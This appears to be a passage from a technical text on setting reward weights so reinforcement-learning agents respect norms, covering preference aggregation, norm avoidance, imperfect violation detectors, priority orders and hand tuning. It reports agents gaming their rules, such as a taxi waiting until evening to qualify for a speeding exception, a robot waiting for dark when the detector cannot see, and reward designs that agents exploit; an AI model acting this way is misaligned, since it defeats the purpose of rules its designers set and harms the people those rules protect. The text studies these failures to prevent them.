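In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use separate questions to learn the reward for each value and the weights. For each value, such as safety, they ask people which of two runs respects it more. They assume that people largely agree on this, and fit one shared reward per value to everyone's answers. They also ask which run each person prefers overall, and use those answers to find the weights.

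The algorithm sorts people into groups, each with its own weights. It starts with several candidate groups and assigns each person to the one whose weights best predict their choices. It then adjusts the weights and the shared rewards to fit those choices better, reassigns people and repeats. Groups that end up empty disappear. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any group's weights, and asks people about that policy's runs too.

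The researchers tested the algorithm on two simulated societies. The first had 15 firefighters with five sets of weights for professionalism and saving lives no matter what. The second had 28 people with 14 sets of weights for a self-driving car, a version of the one that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used to test exact weights. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons held back from the initial data.

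| Measure | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall choices that a person's group weights predict | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Answers about single values that the shared rewards reproduce | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Comparisons on which the two most similar groups differ | 4.9% | 4.4% |

A few groups were therefore enough to predict most choices. But some groups barely differed, and sometimes two led to the same policy. For the firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best possible, though the rest came close.

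The method also needs many answers. Each simulated firefighter gave 300 answers before the online questions started, and each person in the car test gave 400. The researchers built a shared meaning into both societies, so these tests can't show whether real people agree on what safety means.

### Combining several people's weights

A delivery robot on a public street can't follow a different policy for each resident. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, studied a similar case, a traffic light at the junction of two one-way roads. The approaching drivers vote every five seconds for either fewer stops or shorter waits. Majority voting gives the winning objective a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, while proportional voting gives each objective a weight equal to its share of the votes.

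A separate network for each objective rates the two possible actions, and the program adds up the ratings, weighted by the vote. Suppose 60% of drivers vote for fewer stops. The network for stops rates keeping the light as it is at 0.55 and switching it at 0.45, while the network for waiting rates keeping at 0.1 and switching at 0.9. Proportional voting gives 0.63 for switching and 0.37 for keeping, so the light changes, whereas under majority voting it would stay as it is. Proportional voting can therefore let a minority win when it has more at stake.

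In simulations where half of the drivers held each preference, proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of six traffic levels. They tied at one level, and at the remaining one proportional voting led to fewer stops but longer waits. An agent trained only to minimise stops never changed the light and left one road waiting forever, which both voting methods avoided. The researchers didn't test uneven splits or more than two objectives.

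Averaging people's weights can hide a disagreement without producing a compromise. Suppose half of the residents have weights of (0.5, 1), under which the robot should drive straight, and half have weights of (2, 4), under which it should go the long way. Under the average weights of (1.25, 2.5), driving straight scores 5, the detour 4.5 and the long way 4, so the robot drives straight and violates both norms. The residents with the lower weights get the route they prefer, and the others get the worst of the three routes by their own weights, even though everyone's weights counted equally.

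Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the second group claimed weights of (4, 8), the average would be (2.25, 4.5) and the robot would go the long way. Single votes limit how much anyone can exaggerate. Korecki and colleagues point out that voters have no reason to misstate their preferences when there are two options, but may have one when there are three or more.

Pooling everyone's choices is no better. If half of the residents choose the detour and half choose the straight route, the Bradley-Terry update treats them as one inconsistent person and moves the weight towards 1.5, where the two routes tie, even though nobody holds that weight. MORAL avoids this by having one person answer all the questions, but someone still has to choose that person.

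### When most people prefer a violation

People's choices may favour behaviour that a norm was meant to prevent. If most residents want their parcels quickly and rarely walk through the crowd, their answers will lower w₁ until the robot cuts off pedestrians. The algorithm has then inferred the residents' preferences correctly, but the norm existed to protect pedestrians from a robot that acts on those preferences.

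Peschl and colleagues partly answered this by training an agent on the rewards for helping and cleaning, with a program that always rated the run with more broken vases as better. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both sets of demonstrations had avoided the vases, so no positive weights could make breaking them worthwhile.

The researchers say this protection works only if every reward on its own leads to safe behaviour. Their test left out the delivery reward, which doesn't depend on whether vases break. The main experiment included it, and agents that gave deliveries more weight broke more vases. Most agents have a task reward of this kind, so agreement among the demonstrators isn't enough to protect a norm.

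Dividing people into groups, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, keeps a majority from imposing its weights on everyone else, but only if each group can have its own agent. Korecki and colleagues suggest that people should also have a say in which objectives go to a vote. Harland and colleagues argue that no system can know a new user's preferences in advance, so some misalignment is unavoidable and designers should plan for explanations and reparations. That may be reasonable when a chatbot is too wordy, but it is inadequate when a system injures a pedestrian.

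A designer can protect a norm more directly by restricting the distribution in step 3. If every weight below 1.6 on norm 1 starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, whatever people answer. The residents can then decide how much the courtyard matters but can't vote to drive through the crowd. To choose that minimum, though, the designer has to know the threshold of 1.5, which comes from the street map.

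## What no choice of weights can achieve

A designer who knows every threshold on the street map may still want behaviour that no weights produce. Some good policies don't have the highest weighted sum under any weights. In other cases, changing the weights doesn't help because the penalties don't measure what the norm was meant to prevent.

### A compromise that never scores highest

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a back alley that runs past the courtyard. On 60% of trips, a locked gate in the alley forces the robot to cut through the courtyard. The alley has a task value of 5, no violations of norm 1 and an average of 0.6 violations of norm 2. No other policy beats it on all three measures, because the straight route and the detour have higher task values but cross the courtyard on every trip. The long way and staying parked never cross it but have lower task values.

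Even so, no weights make the robot choose the alley, just as none made the guinea pig choose the fourth stash. The alley scores 5 − 0.6w₂. That equals or beats the long way's 4 points only if w₂ is at most 1.67, and the detour's 7 − w₂ only if w₂ is at least 5.

| w₂ | Detour | Alley | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6** | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | **4** | 3.2 | **4** |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | **4** |

If the robot takes the detour on 60% of trips and the long way on the rest, it crosses the courtyard as often as it would by always taking the alley, but its average task value is 5.8. A designer who accepts such mixtures, as in the earlier example with a violation budget, loses nothing by ignoring the alley.

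Randomising isn't always acceptable, though. The city might license only one fixed route. The operator may also find it easier to defend a robot that crosses the residents' courtyard only when the gate is locked than one that decides by coin toss. If the designer allows 0.6 violations and no randomising, the alley is the best policy. Maximising a weighted sum can yield only the long way, which gives up a unit of task value, or a route that exceeds the limit.

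Vamplew and colleagues note that a weighted sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour. Researchers often use non-linear formulas instead. For example, the designer could subtract three times the cube of the expected violations of norm 2. The alley then scores 5 − 3 · 0.6³ = 4.35, while the detour and the long way both score 4. (Squaring isn't enough here, whatever the multiplier.) The designer has to apply the formula to the long-run total. Cubing the count at each step changes nothing, because a single crossing counts as 1, and 1 cubed is 1. As with the max-min target, standard algorithms can't use such a formula directly.

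A designer who ranks the objectives in strict priority order doesn't have this problem, because some set of weights always reproduces that order when the process is finite.

### Arranging for a norm not to apply

Many norms have exceptions, and an agent can bring one about on purpose. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. The agent follows the formal rule but gets around its purpose. In his thesis, Alcaraz compares it to adopting a dog during a Covid lockdown because dog owners may still go for walks. He also describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds to make up the time.

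Alcaraz noticed the problem while testing a simulated taxi that ranked its norms above its task. The taxi was allowed to exceed the speed limit if it was late, and the rules treated any taxi with a passenger in the evening as late. In a version where an empty taxi lost nothing by waiting, the taxi waited until evening so that it could speed. It committed no violations and earned the highest possible reward.

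By his definition, an agent avoids a norm if it does what the norm forbids while an exception applies, unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent can't reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception on a compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have kept the norm in force.

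The thesis words this as if the agent needed both excuses, but its test cases accept either.

A larger penalty can make evading a norm more attractive. Suppose the delivery robot may cross the courtyard if it is running late. It could wait at the depot until it is late and then take the detour through the courtyard, which lowers the task value from 7 to 5 but causes no recorded violation. Assume that w₁ is high enough to protect pedestrians. With w₂ at 1, the robot crosses on time and scores 6. With w₂ above 2, it waits first, so the residents get as much traffic as before and the customers get their parcels late. Each further point of w₂ adds one point to the advantage of waiting over crossing on time, and no weight makes the long way better than waiting.

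A strict priority order leads to the same result. Waiting and the long way both have zero recorded violations, and waiting has the higher task value.

Alcaraz therefore makes the agent track more than violations. It also learns how likely each action is to bring about an exception. He holds the agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. He then proposes three priority orders:

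- Lex ranks violations first, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, then the task reward.
- Lex-C adds two objectives just above the task reward: reaching goals, followed by avoiding non-compliance under any exception. The agent then prefers a compliant route even if an outside event has suspended the norm.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives an exception the agent caused while following the best path to a goal, if that path involved no violations and no non-compliance under exceptions it had caused.

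He tested them on six small problems in which the outcome of every action was certain. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of them, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. In one problem, an obstacle blocks the road, so a car may drive on the pavement, but a longer legal route also exists. Lex drives on the pavement and Lex-C takes the legal route.

To help its neighbours, an energy user may take less than it needs from a shared pool, which entitles it to buy from the national grid. It then buys under Lex-O but not under Lex-C. Alcaraz considers buying correct but suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees.

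These results show that the methods can carry out his definition, but they are weak evidence for larger environments. He built the six problems from the same conditions the definition uses. The test for responsibility is also strict. A tram that waits for a passenger on crutches counts as responsible for a delay because waiting makes the delay more likely. Lex-O can excuse the tram only if the designer listed picking up that passenger as a goal. None of the methods covers two agents that create exceptions for each other.

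For the delivery robot, the designer could add the missing objective, a penalty for crossing the courtyard under an exception that the robot caused. Waiting would then score 5 minus the penalty's weight, so any ordinary weight above 1 would make the long way better.

### When the detector is wrong

The robot's training also depends on a program that detects violations. If the program detects only a fraction d of the crossings, the expected penalty for each one falls from w₂ to d · w₂. The smallest sufficient weights leave almost no margin for missed crossings. With w₂ at 3.01, missing one crossing in 200 lowers the expected penalty to 2.995, below the threshold of 3, and the robot takes the detour every time. A designer who knows the detection rate can correct for it by dividing the threshold by d. If the program detects 90% of crossings, w₂ has to be above 3.33.

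The correction works only if the program misses crossings at random. If its camera can't see the courtyard after dark, the expected penalty at night is zero at any weight. If the robot can choose when to deliver, a higher weight also gives it a reason to wait for dark.

False alarms can be worse, because they penalise the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the program detects 90% of real crossings but also reports a crossing on 60% of trips by the long way, which runs beside the courtyard wall. The long way then scores 4 − 0.6w₂ and the detour 7 − 0.9w₂. The long way beats the detour only if w₂ is above 10, and beats staying parked only if w₂ is below 6.67, so no weight makes the robot go the long way. As w₂ rises, the robot takes the detour until about 7.8 and then stays at the depot. The false alarms have removed the long way from the convex hull. If they occurred on only 10% of trips,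 any w₂ between 3.75 and 40 would make the robot go the long way.

Exceptions add more facts that the program can get wrong. In an example from Alcaraz, a taxi has stopped on the road where stopping is normally forbidden, next to a nearly empty car park. The taxi company argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi, but the police's reply that there is parking nearby prevails, so the taxi receives a penalty. Alcaraz suggests that an image classifier or a language model could supply such facts. If it overlooked the car park, the police's argument would disappear and the taxi would receive no penalty.

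Even a correct penalty doesn't help if the agent can't perceive the difference that matters. Neufeld trained a Pac-Man agent on a weighted sum that included a norm against eating ghosts, then added a permission to eat the blue one. The agent's inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. Despite the permission, it ate only about 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game. With the same norms but a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game, and its average score rose from 1,226 to 1,424.

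### Doing without weights

An agent can also balance a task against norms without combining them into a single sum. The evidence for the methods below comes from small games, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that most approaches to norm-sensitive agents suit fairly small environments.

An agent can learn the objectives separately and apply a strict priority order to the actions in each state. The size of the penalty then doesn't matter, because multiplying every penalty by ten multiplies every violation total by ten and leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

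Neufeld compared this method with a weighted sum on a tiny Pac-Man board with one ghost, which Pac-Man was not allowed to eat. She also tested a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions during play. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

| Learning method | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
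| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Priority order | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Priority order | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The priority order produced the same policy as the weighted sum without anyone having to find a weight. Both agents still ate a ghost about once in seven games. The supervisor prevented nearly all of these violations, so they were avoidable, and incomplete learning probably caused them.

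With the priority order, Pac-Man never left his starting position in a larger maze with two ghosts, because staying there carried no risk of a violation. The agents in this maze estimated values from a few features instead of storing them in a table. With a weighted sum, Pac-Man won 91.9% of games there and ate 0.034 ghosts per game. Another drawback of the priority order is that a designer can't use it directly with an agent that learns from only one reward.

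Small errors matter under a strict order too. If two actions are equally compliant but the agent estimates their compliance at 0.999 and 0.998, the agent discards the second, however much task reward that action would bring. Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerance margin. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and task values of 10, 15 and 20. A strict order selects the first. With a margin of 0.3, the second also qualifies, and the agent chooses it for its higher task value. In a test on a small grid, a taxi with a margin of one violation took a shortcut over the pavement that a taxi under the strict order did not take, and it earned more.

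A fixed threshold works similarly, but its limit doesn't depend on the best available action. If the delivery robot may choose any option with at most 0.6 expected violations of norm 2 and none of norm 1, only the alley, the long way and staying parked qualify. The alley has the highest task value of the three, so the robot takes it, which no choice of weights could make it do.

But the designer has to choose the thresholds, and Alcaraz concedes that the choice may be somewhat arbitrary. A threshold or margin on each decision also doesn't limit the total number of violations. Suppose a robot passes three lawns and can save time by crossing each one. At each lawn, if the robot assumes it will comply afterward, crossing adds only one expected violation. A margin of one allows that every time, so the robot crosses all three. To prevent this, the designer would have to include past violations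 in the state, which makes the learning problem larger.

At every step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into logical formulas, and a theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden. The agent then chooses from the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor allows those that break the least. The logic distinguishes rules about what the agent must do from rules about what counts as what. In Neufeld's game, for example, Pac-Man had to be benevolent. Under separate rules, eating a ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person wasn't benevolent.

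Such a system handles exceptions well. In the larger maze, Pac-Man had ignored the permission because his inputs didn't distinguish colours. The supervisor could read the colours directly, and an agent trained only on the task and then supervised ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones.

The supervisor lacks foresight. On the tiny board, it stopped an agent trained only on the task from eating any ghosts, but the agent's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. The agent had learned to play without the norm, and the supervisor blocked its moves without giving it a better plan. Neufeld compares this to a car that gets no warning that it may not enter private land until it reaches the edge, and then has to turn back. Combining the supervisor with either of the other methods gave the best results, because those agents had learned to take the norm into account when planning.

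A supervisor that looks only one step ahead can also make violations unavoidable later. In the larger maze, the supervised agent trained only on the task ate 0.043 ghosts per game, slightly more than the unsupervised agent with a weighted sum. Neufeld suggests that the supervised agent got trapped between two ghosts and had to eat one. Alcaraz adds that a small violation now is sometimes better than a worse one later, but a supervisor that only filters the current actions can't plan for this.

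A supervisor also relies on the exceptions and facts that people and sensors give it. If the rules let a late robot cross the courtyard, the supervisor will allow the crossing even when the robot made itself late on purpose.

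## Computed weights compared with weights set by hand

Most designers use none of the methods described so far. They pick some weights, train an agent, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how teams behind published self-driving agents said they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that explained their process had written a weighted sum and revised it by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

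### What happens when experts tune rewards

Booth and colleagues also tested how well trial and error works. They gave 30 people, mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

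A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but nearly everyone added something to help the agent learn. Of the final rewards, 83% still made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

The main mistake was to rate how good each situation is and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent's best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step.

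Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had also tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That share is probably an overestimate, because someone who tried four rewards had nine chances to be counted among the 15 (three other rewards with three algorithms each).

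However, a larger experiment without participants supports the finding. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07. Two rewards picked at random therefore kept their order about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. These rankings count performance throughout training, so they partly reflect how fast the agents learned. Computed weights have the same weakness, because the proofs concern the optimal policy and not how easily an algorithm finds it.

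Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Participants saw 15 pairs of recorded runs, with an expert's preference for each pair, and adjusted the weights to match those preferences. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Agents trained on these six people's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, so one person's weights must have worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never.

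The groups are tiny, but four failures out of five is a poor result for practitioners with advanced degrees. Those who didn't see the score adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and those who saw it about 44 times. They could make so many changes only because they didn't train an agent after each one. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), found that the same score also helped practitioners choose between finished rewards.

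Tuning by hand isn't always this hard. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that changing the weight on distance to the target by a factor of 1,000 made hardly any difference, as long as effort carried no penalty. Adding an effort penalty required more careful tuning, because too large a weight on effort made the arm fail its task.

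None of these studies involved norms, and Booth and colleagues gave participants a clear measure of success. A designer balancing a task against several norms often has no such measure, so the designer's problem is probably harder.

Language models can now adjust the weights, which saves labour but can't correct a bad measure of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after seeing how the trained agents did. Later rounds mainly tuned coefficients and brought smaller gains. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the agents. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but all nine looked unnatural to them. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000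 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### A robot with four hand-set norm weights

The simulated cleaning robot in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) has four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt people (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and protect people from injury (40,000). The robot can suspend a norm at any step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, with later penalties discounted by γ = 0.99. The plan it chooses can therefore depend heavily on the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't derive these weights, and they acknowledge that their method needs them in advance.

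In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor and a person is on the phone in the next room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. The robot could instead warn the person and leave the glass. The penalty for that is about 4 for the possible interruption plus 100 for a floor that stays dirty forever (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), so the robot gives the warning.

The smallest of the four weights, the 1 for cleaning, needs the most care, though nobody could tell that from the numbers alone. If it were 2, the warning would carry a penalty of 204 and the robot would damage itself instead. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 would have the same effect. The weight of 40,000 is much larger than it needs to be. In another scenario, where the robot can't warn anyone and the person has a one in eight chance of walking in at each step, the researchers' own comparison implies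 that any weight above about 1,600 would make the robot remove the glass.

### Labour, cost and guarantees

A designer who computes the weights avoids adjusting them repeatedly, but must first define the penalties and state a target. The exact method also requires the probability of every outcome. With one norm and a fast simulation, trying five weights by hand is often less work.

Setting the weights by hand may also take less computing. Fifty adjustments in Pac-Man, with one five-hour training run each, would take 250 core-hours, compared with 2,500 for the automated search. But if the designer has to see each result before making the next change, the process would take over ten days. The designer would also judge each set of weights by a single run, while the search averaged the results of five.

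Only the exact method guarantees that the optimal policy follows the ranking, and only for the environment the designer described. After a search or manual tuning, the designer has to rely on tests of the finished agent. If the agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of runs would have a violation, regardless of how they chose the weights.

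When the norms change, a designer who set the weights by hand has to tune them again, while a designer with a written ranking can add the new norm and rerun the computation.

Changes in the environment are harder to notice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a hand-designed reward is only evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) also warns that reward design assumes a stable environment. The situations that reveal a problem can look harmless. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

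Computed weights depend on the environment as much as weights set by hand, but the computation shows which changes matter. For example, at weights of (2, 4), the delivery robot keeps taking the long route until the straight route's task value rises by more than 2.

An outsider can't check a list of weights without knowing the rewards, the discount factor, what ends a run and how long a time step lasts. Only one of the ten papers examined most closely in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reported all of these.

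With this information and a ranking, the outsider can check the weights for a small, known environment much more easily than compute them. The outsider applies the ranking one objective at a time to find the policy it selects, then solves an ordinary problem with the weighted sum as the reward and compares the results. The same check works for guessed weights if the designer wrote down a target to check them against.

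### Where human judgment enters

Whichever algorithm computes the weights, someone still has to choose the order of the norms, the size of the budget, the base of the score or the people to ask, and often a safety margin. Before running the automated search for Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues used hand-set weights to choose the training algorithm and how long to train the agents. They also chose the range of weights to search.

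These choices are easier to discuss than raw weights because people can understand them without knowing the reward scale. "At most one courtyard crossing per hundred trips" means the same to a resident, an engineer and a court. Laws often already set limits or priorities of this kind. Neufeld and colleagues also argue that designers are more likely to know which norms should come first than which weights will produce that order. The experiments with practitioners support this claim, since even trained people often failed to foresee how their numbers would affect the agent's behaviour.

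On the other hand, a ranking can be easy to agree on because it hides the trade-off. People may agree to put pedestrians before parcels without realizing that the robot might then never leave the depot. A budget of 1% also needs a reason why it isn't 2%, and the base of a score has no meaning outside its formula. The delivery robot delivers its parcel at a base of 8 and stays parked at 10, but it would be hard to explain to a customer why 8 is right. A weight at least makes the trade-off explicit. If a company says that it will accept three minutes of delay to avoid one trip through the courtyard, residents can object to that figure.

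Rankings and budgets are therefore easier to justify when the norm already comes with a priority or a limit, such as a legal maximum. The base of a score is no easier to justify than a weight. Designers can also publish the weight that follows from their target, so that critics can object to either number. With a budget of 0.5 courtyard crossings per trip, for example, the delivery robot gives up 3 units of task value for each further crossing it avoids.

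### How large the margin should be

At the delivery robot's smallest sufficient weights, (1.5, 3.01), the long way beats the detour and the straight route by only 0.01 points. An agent that learns from experience can only estimate these scores. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the long way has the highest estimated score only about 36% of the time. The robot therefore violates a norm in almost two thirds of cases, even though the weights were computed correctly.

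In a simulation, a penalty is only a number, so there is little reason to stay this close to the threshold. The designer can set the margin ε in the linear program based on the expected error. If every estimate is off by at most e, the better of two routes can be scored e too low and the worse one e too high, so ε should be larger than 2e to keep the agent from confusing them. With e = 0.1, weights of (1.5, 3.21) are enough. If the environment may change, the designer should also add to ε the largest expected gain of a rival route over the intended one.

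To measure e, the designer can train several agents at provisional weights and compare their estimates with the totals they receive in tests. The tests should also make the agents drive routes they would normally reject, because agents rarely take those routes late in training and may estimate their totals poorly.

Larger weights can increase the error, because bigger penalties make the totals harder to estimate. In a neural network, a mistake about one route can also affect the estimates for others. Suppose e = 0.1 + k · w₂ for every route and w₁ stays at 1.5. The long way is then w₂ − 3 points ahead of both the detour and the straight route, and 4 points ahead of staying parked. Both gaps must exceed 2e.

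| k | To rule out violations, w₂ must be above | To rule out parking, w₂ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 3.56 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 6.33 |

When k is 0.05, the designer has a wide range to choose from and can safely set w₂ at 10. At 0.25, the range is narrow. At 0.3, no weight is reliable, because any penalty large enough to keep the robot out of the courtyard could also make it stay at the depot. The designer first has to reduce the errors, for example by training longer. Since e may grow with the weights, the designer should measure it again after each increase.

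### Choosing a method

In a small, known environment with a few norms that the designer can rank, exact computation with a margin is the best choice. For a single agent that doesn't need to keep learning, the designer can skip the weights and install the selected policy directly. Setting weights by hand is also reasonable if there is only one norm, training takes minutes and a wide range of weights works. The designer should write down the target first and test the agent in layouts not used for tuning. If other people will train agents on the same reward, the tests should include a second learning algorithm.

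When there are many norms and the environment is large, computing the weights exactly is infeasible, and guessing them quickly becomes unreliable, as Roy and colleagues found with only three requirements. Multipliers are a good choice if the designer can give each norm a budget, and they have worked with five requirements. A search is better if it is easier to grade the agent's behaviour as a whole, but Neufeld and colleagues tested theirs with no more than three weights.

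If people don't agree on how to rank the norms, an exact computation would only enforce the ranking of whoever entered it. The designer can instead infer weights from the choices of a group of people, and set a minimum weight for any norm that protects people outside that group. The designer can also train several policies and let the people affected choose between them after seeing what each one does. If they still disagree, they need a way to reach a decision, such as a vote or a regulator, before anyone computes weights.

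If a hard limit on violations applies to an average, such as a monthly quota of noisy trips, the designer can express it directly as a violation budget. If no single run may exceed the limit, weights are not enough, because a penalty discourages violations without making them impossible. The designer then needs a supervisor that looks more than one step ahead, preferably combined with penalties during training.
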